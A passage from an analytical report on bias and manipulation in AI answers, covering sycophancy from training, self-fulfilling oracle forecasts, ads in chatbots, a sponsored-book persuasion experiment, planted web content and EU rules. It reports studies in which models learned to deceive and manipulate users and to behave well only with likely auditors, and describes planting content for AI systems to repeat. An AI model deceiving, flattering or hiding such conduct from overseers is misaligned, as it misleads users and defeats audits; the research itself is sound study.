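AI summaries can also reduce bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of news articles were usually less partisan than the originals. Microsoft's Edge browser gave 53% of right-leaning articles a more neutral summary, Google's Chrome 28% and Perplexity's Comet 19%. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles and found that the summaries were still slanted, in directions that varied with the model. These results are compatible because toning down one article's language is a different task from giving many articles due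 weight, and a search answer requires both.

### When a forecast makes itself true

Even if operators rewarded a system only for being right, they might not avoid these problems. AI safety researchers have long discussed such a system under the name "oracle", an AI that answers questions and can't otherwise act. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and recounts an early objection by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system built to find correct answers has a goal and might seek more computing power to achieve it.

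In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from the simpler problem that an oracle acts on the world through the people who read its answers. They suggest that "very weak manipulative Oracles" already exist, such as news aggregators that reinforce what their users think.

Suppose people ask an oracle whether a bank will survive the month. The bank is in decent shape and has a 90% chance of surviving, which stays the same if the oracle predicts survival. If the oracle predicts failure, depositors rush to take their money out, and the bank's chance of failing rises to 97%. These percentages are invented.

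| Answer | Proves right if people read it | Proves right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank is sound" | 90% | 90% |
| "The bank will fail" | 97% | 10% |

An oracle rewarded for accuracy does better by predicting that the bank will fail, and that prediction raises the chance of failure from 10% to 97%. The oracle can learn to do this by trial and error, without any ill will towards the bank or even a concept of a bank run, provided that some of the forecasts it learns from were public.

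Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't fix this. A common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Suppose the oracle can publish either "10% chance of failure" or "97% chance of failure", and each turns out to be exactly right about the odds it creates. The average penalties are

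$$0.10 \times 0.90^2 + 0.90 \times 0.10^2 = 0.090$$

$$0.97 \times 0.03^2 + 0.03 \times 0.97^2 \approx 0.029$$

The alarming forecast has the lower penalty because it makes the bank's future more predictable. Krueger and colleagues' software could likewise improve its predictions by making its users more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose fixing this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. Perhaps one time in a hundred, a program hides the answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its reward therefore depends only on the right-hand column of the table, where "the bank is sound" wins by 90% to 10%.

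The remedy has several drawbacks. The oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and whoever asked that question gets no answer. They can't ask a second oracle either, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The forecasts people do read also predict only what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but never did on published ones.

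Hidden scoring also requires an outcome that a program can check. It could work for share prices and bank failures, but no later event will show whether an answer summarised the case for bus lanes fairly.

They also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers, to stop a very capable system from persuading people to release it. This wouldn't save the bank, since even an oracle limited to two answers could start a run. They accept that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer makes it come true.

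Self-fulfilling forecasts are probably a minor problem for AI answers now, because most questions people ask aren't about events that an answer could bring about. But developers routinely train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and an answer can influence the person judging it.

### Training on approval

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, using large amounts of it, and then to imitate example answers (instruction tuning). In the last stage, preference training, people or software choose between pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Critics have long blamed preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

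A small bias among the people comparing answers can have a large effect. Suppose a user states something false, and the model can agree or correct it. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, the odds that it agrees change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{\text{share of raters who prefer agreement}}{\text{share who prefer correction}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

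The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training holds the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model agreed one time in five before training (odds of 1 to 4), 55% of raters prefer agreement, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by 55/45 raised to the power $1/\beta = 10$, which is about 7.4. The odds become 1.86 to 1, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If 55% of raters preferred correction instead, agreement would fall to about 3%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that score well.

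Human raters seem to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

Training models directly on users' reactions can teach them worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor could easily miss this, because 50 test conversations with randomly chosen users have a 36%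 chance of including no vulnerable user. It takes about 150 conversations to bring that chance below 5%. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such a reward can teach a model, but not how often this happens in products.

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. In one test, users described their beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions. The models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time before instruction tuning and 80% to 92% afterwards. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

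*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models. Those that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. They rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but every version that had gone through later training showed this habit. This fits with the other paper, because later training includes instruction tuning. But these are small models, and a company that trains a much larger one on millions of thumbs-up clicks may get different results.

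The origin of the flattery matters to an assessor because a company can truthfully say that it doesn't train on user ratings and still have chosen example answers that flatter. Yang and colleagues argue that an origin in the examples puts more of the responsibility on developers, who choose them, and less on users' preferences. The assessor should therefore ask for the instruction-tuning data as well as the ratings.

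### Does flattery mislead people?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an adviser who takes the user's side did not push people further in the direction they were already leaning, though 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the results expected it to. The experiment gave 1,500 participants a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

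The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used it. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to even a flattering chatbot giving people facts and objections they hadn't considered, and to people allowing for flattery when they expected it. A version told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chatbot. Users also found this version less useful, which counts against the idea that competition for customers must make chatbots ever more flattering.

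Steve Rathje and colleagues, whose experiments PsyPost describes, found that talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that in that research only models explicitly made more or less agreeable changed attitudes, while standard models had no such effect. The subject may also matter, since someone deciding how to invest wants to be right, while someone discussing gun control may want an ally.

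Rathje's participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This matters for judging manipulation because people can't allow for a slant they don't notice. In other experiments that Tech Policy Press reported on, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. A high approval score is therefore poor evidence that an answer informed anyone, and operators that rely on such scores should also check whether users got the facts right.

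### When Google declines to summarise politics

An operator can also avoid a contested question by not answering it. Google says it withholds Overviews on sensitive or rapidly changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria. In the American audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, which used trending queries from March and April 2026, Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 13.7% of all queries. They appeared for 26.6% of health queries, although health is also a sensitive topic. Overviews also appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of other queries.

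Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student in Australia, found that nearly half of the political and news searches in the study produced an Overview, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). The data cover more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025. This audit and the one that found a rate of 7.5% used different countries and kinds of query, so the gap between them doesn't show that Google became more cautious.

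In the Australian audit, queries about political issues got longer explanations than queries about political news, often without prominent links beside the text. For some searches, especially those about politicians, Google displayed a message that no Overview was available. Users can't tell from the message whether the cause was a lack of reliable information, a technical limit or a deliberate choice. A refusal leaves the ordinary results in place, so it is one of the less worrying ways to handle politics, but only if Google applies it evenly. An auditor can check this by comparing how often identically worded searches for rival politicians get an Overview.

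### What a good answer would contain

People who accuse chatbots of political bias often disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like. A city resident who asks "Should we build bus lanes?" could get any of these:

- **Balance:** "Supporters say bus lanes shorten journeys. Opponents say they cost too much and slow down cars."
- **Consensus:** "Most research supports bus lanes."
- **Checkable reasons:** "Seven of nine studies found shorter bus journeys, but all seven used data from the same city. Whether the gain is worth the money depends on what else the city would spend it on."

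Many critics treat a lack of balance as bias. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder objects that balance would mean treating facts as opinions, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

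That reply works only for some questions. GPT-5.5 also argued for higher taxes on the wealthy and against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Research can inform both debates but can't settle them, because people also disagree about fairness and punishment. The Manhattan Institute makes roughly the same distinction, and wants AI systems to give accurate facts while staying neutral between lawful views about values. Brookings accepts that chatbots have tended to lean liberal, sometimes by design, but would be alarmed if developers moved them to the right to please officials.

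A consensus reported by a language model may not be a consensus among experts. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* points out that models reproduce what is frequent in their training text, so majority accounts of history and science may crowd out minority ones. A reader told that "most research supports bus lanes" can't tell whether the model is reporting what most experts think or what most web pages say.

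An answer with checkable reasons tells the reader why the evidence favours one side and how far to trust it. Such answers are longer, and a model can still leave out reasons that point the other way. If only 1% of visits lead to a cited source, as the click data suggest, a link doesn't make a claim checkable in practice. The answer itself therefore has to state the number of studies and their main weakness.

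Some researchers would rather give users a choice. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a web app that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. The labels remove the deception, since someone who picks the conservative answer knows it is conservative. But people may pick whatever reinforces their beliefs, a worry the Manhattan Institute has raised about politically diverse AI systems. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

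An answer to the bus-lane question can combine these approaches, as suggested earlier for a results page, by giving the evidence on journey times first, then both sides' views on spending. Voting advice calls for more restraint. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for, and such a recommendation gives voters little they can check.

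An assessor can test whether a system keeps facts and values apart by asking about bus lanes twice, once as a shopkeeper who fears losing customers and once as a passenger who is tired of waiting. The answers may differ in their examples and in which practical concerns they cover first, but they should agree on how many studies found shorter journeys and how reliable those studies are. The assessor should repeat the test on accounts with some history, because ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions carry information about a user into later conversations, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains.

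## Detecting paid and planted influence in AI answers

An AI answer can give different users the same facts and still favour a company that paid for the mention. It can also repeat a claim that someone published in the hope that AI systems would pick it up. Readers can rarely detect either kind of influence from the text. Paid influence has become a more pressing worry in 2026 because ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode now carry advertising.

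### Where the advertisements are

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are shown to adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go tier, but not to subscribers on more expensive plans. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. It promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics during the test, and from users it believes are under 18. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

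Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design consistent with that promise. Advertising runs on separate services, models and code. One language model reads the chat and selects candidate ads, an auction determines placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the reply. But OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which *Reimagining advertising with AI*, also from OpenAI, describes as agents sponsored by businesses that users can talk to after clicking an ad. The promise about ChatGPT's answers presumably doesn't cover these agents.

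Google has shown ads in AI Mode since May 2025. In October 2026 it announced ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and began showing ads after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that ads can appear "directly within or alongside" AI responses, in sections labelled "Sponsored". *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a paid listing in the middle of a response. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reports that American advertisers can't opt out and that Google doesn't report results for each turn of a conversation. So even the advertiser can't tell when in the conversation a user saw the ad.

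Some of Google's experiments make ads less distinct from answers. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September Google tested ads that looked like ordinary AI Mode text with ordinary links, under a "Sponsored" label. In October, Google seemed to be mixing paid and unpaid products under a line that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz, who has written about search engines for many years, examined screenshots for *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026) but wasn't sure whether the items under "All products" were ads.

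Google has also been testing ad formats that include an "independent AI explainer" about the product, written by its Gemini model. *Ads in AI Mode and GML 2026 highlights*, a summary by the marketing agency Browser Media, reports that in one format a labelled ad can appear in AI Mode's list of recommendations. OpenAI promises that payment doesn't affect the answer, whereas Google promises that a label will mark whatever somebody paid for and that the explainer beside it is independent. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* quotes Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising business, as saying that "the best ads must be answers", which makes it hard to say what keeping ads out of answers would mean.

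Google may next bring ads to its other assistant, the Gemini app. Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*, reported in December that Google plans to use conversations in the app to identify when people might want to buy something. Perplexity, a smaller AI search company, decided against ads because it concluded that even clearly labelled ones could undermine trust in its answers, according to the newsletter ethicore.

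OpenAI reported in March that ads in ChatGPT had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports Google's claim that people click on sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as on unpaid ones. These results would be expected if the ads were useful, but also if people didn't notice which items were ads. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a critical post on the blog Pixel Envy, questions whether ChatGPT's grey background separates ads from answers, and notes that the coloured background behind Google's search ads faded to white over the years.

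### Choosing a book from a chatbot with something to sell

To test whether people notice promoted recommendations, researchers have to know which ones are promoted. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) therefore promoted products themselves. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

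The software secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore, on average, as good a match for the reader as the others, and participants who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. On the search page, sponsored books filled the top two of every ten places. One version of the chatbot listed them first, with the same neutral descriptions as the rest. In the other three versions, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The first of these added nothing else, the second showed a warning and "Sponsored" labels on the screen, and the third also told the model to hide what it was doing.

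| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
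| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Position mattered surprisingly little. The search page's 22.4% isn't reliably different from chance, and the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first didn't do reliably better than the search page. This may be because people choosing a novel read further down a list than people looking up a fact. But telling the chatbot to persuade gained sponsored books another 34 readers in every 100, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

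Hiding the intent made the chatbot much less effective. Its advantage over simply listing the promoted products first fell from 34 readers in 100 to 14. On these figures, an operator that wanted to promote products without being caught would lose more than half of the extra sales, but would still sell a good deal more than by listing them first.

With labels, participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that labels don't work. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, and the comparison is also uncertain because one group took part in January and the other in February. Even a 12-point fall, though, would leave nearly half the participants choosing a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

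### What people noticed

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% noticed anything, but those who did were correct about 80% of the time. The low score is therefore mostly due to people who noticed nothing.

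The 35.1% in the labelled version is odd, since the answers were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. People may also not think of a clearly marked ad as bias, and so may answer "no" to a question about bias. We therefore can't infer from the score how many people overlooked the labels.

Participants missed differences in how the chatbot described sponsored books and other books. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and used superlatives and emotional language far more often. The chatbot also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes, while describing the others flatly and adding caveats. It rarely made outright false claims. The flat descriptions and caveats were the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book, more so than praise. This is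 only a correlation, because the researchers did not control when the models used each tactic. Still, it is consistent with the earlier evidence about selection, since readers can check an extravagant claim about one book more easily than they can notice that four others were undersold.

The labels didn't change how the chatbot argued. Two of the definitions compared earlier lead to different conclusions about this version. Under Susser and colleagues' test, the warning makes the influence much less hidden, although a user who knows that a book is sponsored may not realise that the chatbot is disparaging its rivals. Under Klenk's test, the chatbot is more clearly manipulative. Even with labels, the software chose the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot would have pushed them whether or not the reader had any reason to want them.

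### Would they still choose it?

Salvi and colleagues also ran something close to the endorsement test. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take one dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained that the experiment was about AI persuasion, and let everyone decide again. The books cost $7.40 on average, but only between 30% and 39% of participants kept them even before the disclosure.

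In the versions that persuaded, the share of people who kept their book then fell by about five percentage points. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

On one reading, most people stood by their choice even after the disclosure. Before it, persuaded participants had kept their books about as often as everyone else, so the chatbot hadn't talked them into something they valued less. A defender of the chatbot could reasonably say that it helped people find books they were happy with, and that the sponsor's motive is no more relevant than a bookseller's.

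The five-point fall is bigger than it looks, though, because about two-thirds of participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Among the roughly 35% who had kept a book, the fall amounts to about one person in seven. Many of them had books that nobody had promoted. If sponsored and unsponsored books were equally likely to be kept, and the whole fall came from people who had kept sponsored ones, nearly a quarter of those people changed their minds about the openly persuasive chatbot's recommendation.

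The other reading is that the chatbot had already shaped people's preference before anyone asked about it. People who kept a sponsored book had first read several paragraphs about why it would suit them and a few lukewarm words about its rivals. They learned this from the disclosure, but knowing it didn't undo the influence. They could also only exchange the book for a dollar, not for another book. This is an example of Ashton and Franklin's problem, in which an influence produces the approval that later seems to excuse it.

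I lean towards this second reading, mainly because a fairer test would have been easy to run and might have given a different result. After the disclosure, the researchers could have shown people neutral descriptions of every book the chatbot had mentioned and let them choose again. If most people returned to the sponsored book, that would be good evidence that they endorsed their choice. If sponsored choices fell back towards 20%, the apparent endorsement came largely from the sales pitch.

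In the labelled version, participants knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, but the later disclosure still reduced the share who kept their book by 5.0 points. Participants learned little new about sponsorship from the disclosure, but it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some of the fall may be annoyance at that word. An assessor who uses the endorsement test should therefore try more than one honest wording and report the answers to each.

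### From the experiment to the products

The models promoted books because researchers told them to, so the results show what leading models of early 2026 could do when instructed, not that ChatGPT, AI Mode or any other product does it. ChatGPT's ads appear below the reply, and OpenAI says they don't influence it. They are more like the experiment's chatbot that only changed the order of books, which had little effect. Google's explainers are harder to classify because a model writes persuasive-looking text next to a paid placement. Whether they resemble the experiment's labelled persuasion depends on Google's instructions to Gemini.

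The effects could be larger or smaller in real shopping. Participants made one choice about a cheap product in a session of about 11 minutes, and weren't spending their own money. People buying a laptop would probably check elsewhere. But an advertiser would aim its products at likely buyers, while the researchers picked books at random. The books they picked also suited the reader about as well as the alternatives, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could sell people something clearly worse, which would do the most harm.

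An earlier experiment came closer to what OpenAI promises not to do. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its replies. They compared replies with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads among 179 participants. About half the labelled group noticed no ads. Some people saw the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several instead asked the chatbot about the ads.

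Participants found replies with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than replies without ads, even though adding ads had slightly lowered the model's scores on some standard tests. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator that looked only at satisfaction ratings would conclude that it should remove the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly found that people rated their experience with every version of the chatbot above the search page, even the versions that worked against their interests. OpenAI's finding that ads don't hurt trust is weak evidence for the same reason. The important question is whether people still trust the answers once they know how the ads work.

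After Tang and colleagues told participants about the embedded ads, the participants called the practice manipulative and deceptive. Yet most participants in Salvi and colleagues' study kept their books. These results are compatible because someone can like a novel and still object to how they came to buy it. The objection to the method seems more informative for judging manipulation, since a good outcome can be luck.

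### Content written for AI systems to repeat

Companies can also get into AI answers without paying the operator, by tailoring web content so that AI systems are more likely to mention or recommend them or their products. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. The Marketplace radio programme *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) discussed a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

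An invented brand makes a good test because nobody had ever used the deodorant, so any praise for it must have come, directly or indirectly, from the researcher. With a real brand, an auditor would have to work out whether the chatbot recommended it because of planted reviews or because people like it. But an invented brand is also an easy case, because there were no independent reviews to contradict the planted material. Persuading a chatbot that a well-known deodorant causes rashes would presumably be harder.

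A system is therefore much more likely to retrieve planted pages when little else exists on a subject. Suppose it retrieves five pages at random from those that match a question, and someone has planted four. If there are only six genuine pages, the chance of retrieving at least one planted page is 98%. If there are a thousand, the chance is about 2%. Real systems don't retrieve at random, and people who plant content try to make it look especially relevant, so both figures may be too low, but the chance should still be higher when there are few genuine pages. Obscure products, local politicians and new terms are easier to misrepresent than subjects that thousands of people have written about.

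Propaganda can work in the same way. A government could publish one claim on many websites that look like independent news outlets, and a language model might treat the repetition as agreement. This is the same problem as the seven bus-lane studies that all used the same data, except that here the duplication is deliberate. Readers who visited the sites might notice that they were recent, anonymous and oddly alike, but an AI answer shows only a sentence and perhaps a few links, which hardly anyone opens.

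A firm that describes its product clearly and truthfully, so that chatbots get the details right, helps inform people rather than manipulating them. It becomes manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition when the source is hidden, because readers assume that praise from apparent customers comes from real ones. The manipulator is then the marketer or government, and the chatbot's operator may not know about it or want any part in it.

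Operators can't claim to be unaware of the general problem, though. In 2026, Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. One obvious difficulty is that a planted review and an honest one can contain the same words, so the text alone may not reveal which is which. On Baron's view of recklessness, an operator's responsibility would depend on how hard it looks for manipulation and what it does about the cases outsiders report.

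### Tracing a recommendation to its cause

Suppose ChatGPT keeps recommending one brand of mattress, and an auditor wants to find out whether payment is responsible. OpenAI lets people on the free tier turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The auditor could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask the same shopping questions from all of them. This is better than comparing free accounts with expensive ones, which may differ in other ways.

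If the brand normally appears in 20% of replies, the auditor would need roughly 1,100 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. About 20 from each would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. The auditor should also compare the length of the descriptions and the number of caveats, because a reply can name every brand and still favour one. In the book experiment, promotion was clearest in these two measures.

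This comparison would miss any payment that affected everyone's answers, whether ads were on or off. To catch that, the auditor could record how often replies mention a company before and after it starts advertising, and compare the change with that of rivals that don't advertise. But companies often start campaigns just after launching a product, and reviews of that product could also explain a rise in mentions, so only the operator's records could show whether payment caused it.

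An auditor can look for planted content in a different way, by asking the question with web search on and then off. If the mattress appears only when search is on, the recommendation probably depends on the retrieved pages, and the auditor can check who wrote them, when they appeared and whether they all go back to one source. If it appears either way, the recommendation may come from the model's training. Planting would still be possible, because the training text may have included planted pages.

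## Which safeguards work and what the law requires

Once an auditor has found why a system made a recommendation, they still have to ask for a remedy that fits the cause. A label can disclose a payment, but it doesn't fix a feed whose training led it to favour angry posts. The European Union has the most detailed rules, mainly in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, and in the AI Act. The United States relies more on general rules against deception, and its protection of free speech limits what further rules lawmakers can pass.

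### Labels for paid content

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sent letters in 2002 advising search engines to separate paid results from unpaid ones. Its staff repeated the advice in 2013, after noticing that the labels and shading had become harder to see. They reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank unpaid results by relevance, so an advertisement that looks like an unpaid result can deceive them. They recommended both a text label and a visual cue, such as a border, and applied the same principle to newer formats such as voice assistants. Advertising in an AI answer would presumably need a disclosure too. But the letters are only guidance, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case.

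EU consumer law is stricter. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes showing people search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher position. Enforcers don't have to show that the practice misled anyone.

Labels work against hidden payments only if readers notice them and draw the right conclusion. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels had at most a modest effect on what people chose. The FTC's advice concerns payments from other companies, so it doesn't clearly cover a search engine that promotes its own shopping service.

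### Warnings about slanted results

A warning can address a slanted ranking whatever its cause. Epstein and colleagues tested warnings in 2017 with 3,600 people, most of them American, who had to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Everyone could open the same 30 pages. One group saw them in a slanted order with no warning. A second group also saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

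| | No warning | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the favoured candidate's supporters (VMP) | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Approximate net gain per 100 people | 20 | 11 | 7 |
| Participants who mentioned bias afterwards | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The middle row assumes that half the participants supported the favoured candidate before searching. The marks seem to have helped by changing what people read. Participants who had them could see that the results began to favour the other candidate at the sixteenth place, and they spent more time on the pages there.

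Without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who didn't. With the banner, the reverse seemed to be true. Fewer than 100 people noticed the bias unaided, and they may have differed from the rest, for example in how closely they read the top results. Still, the experiment suggests that a vague sense that something is wrong protects people less than being told which candidate the results favour. Epstein and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on vaccine searches, in which generic warnings did little unless they included clear factual information.

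Alternating the two candidates' pages worked best, and the researchers say it eliminated the effect. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate for people to move towards. As the six-article example showed, alternation can still give a small advantage to whichever side comes first. Equal space suits a contest between two candidates, but it would create false balance on a question such as whether bus lanes shorten journeys.

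The warnings in the experiment were always correct, because the researchers had built the slant themselves. An operator that slants its results on purpose won't add a warning. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a browser extension that detects bias automatically, but they cite research in which trained human coders identified biased language with under 60% accuracy. False alarms could also do harm, because the detailed warnings made more people switch away from the favoured candidate. Whoever controlled the extension could influence voters by attaching warnings to fair pages. Neither the DSA nor US federal law specifically requires search engines to warn users about slanted rankings.

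### Explanations and feeds without profiling

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them easily where the ranked items appear. The rule targets hidden influence, since users can't make reasonable assumptions about a feed if nobody tells them what it is for.

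But a few general sentences may be enough to comply with the law. "We show posts you are likely to interact with" accurately describes many feeds but wouldn't help a reader work out what is missing. Even a precise explanation may not help. Many of Enke's participants passed a quiz on the selection rule and still ignored the hidden numbers.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* defines very large platforms and search engines as those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The requirement addresses manipulation that depends on targeting, such as picking frightening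 stories for users whom profiling has identified as nervous.

The non-personalised option doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the country's most-shared posts uses no personal profile but still favours posts that make people angry enough to share them. Turning off personalisation may also come too late, since long-time X users who switched to the chronological feed kept roughly the same opinions.

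Users who choose a feed that is not based on profiling also need to be able to keep it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram do so, after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed.

### Risk assessments and access for researchers

Operators can't explain effects they have never looked for, so Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks from their services and algorithms every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These rules come closest to addressing harm that nobody planned. The reports also record what a company knew and when, which an assessor needs to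 judge recklessness.

In November 2026 the Commission applied these rules to TikTok's main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it, which can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the system treats repeated viewing of such videos as a positive sign of interest. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok neither assessed nor reduced this risk adequately. TikTok disputes the findings.

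The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok wanted to make anyone unhappy, or that the feed harmed a particular teenager. That makes a case much easier to bring than one alleging manipulation, but it also means a breach wouldn't show that TikTok manipulated its users.

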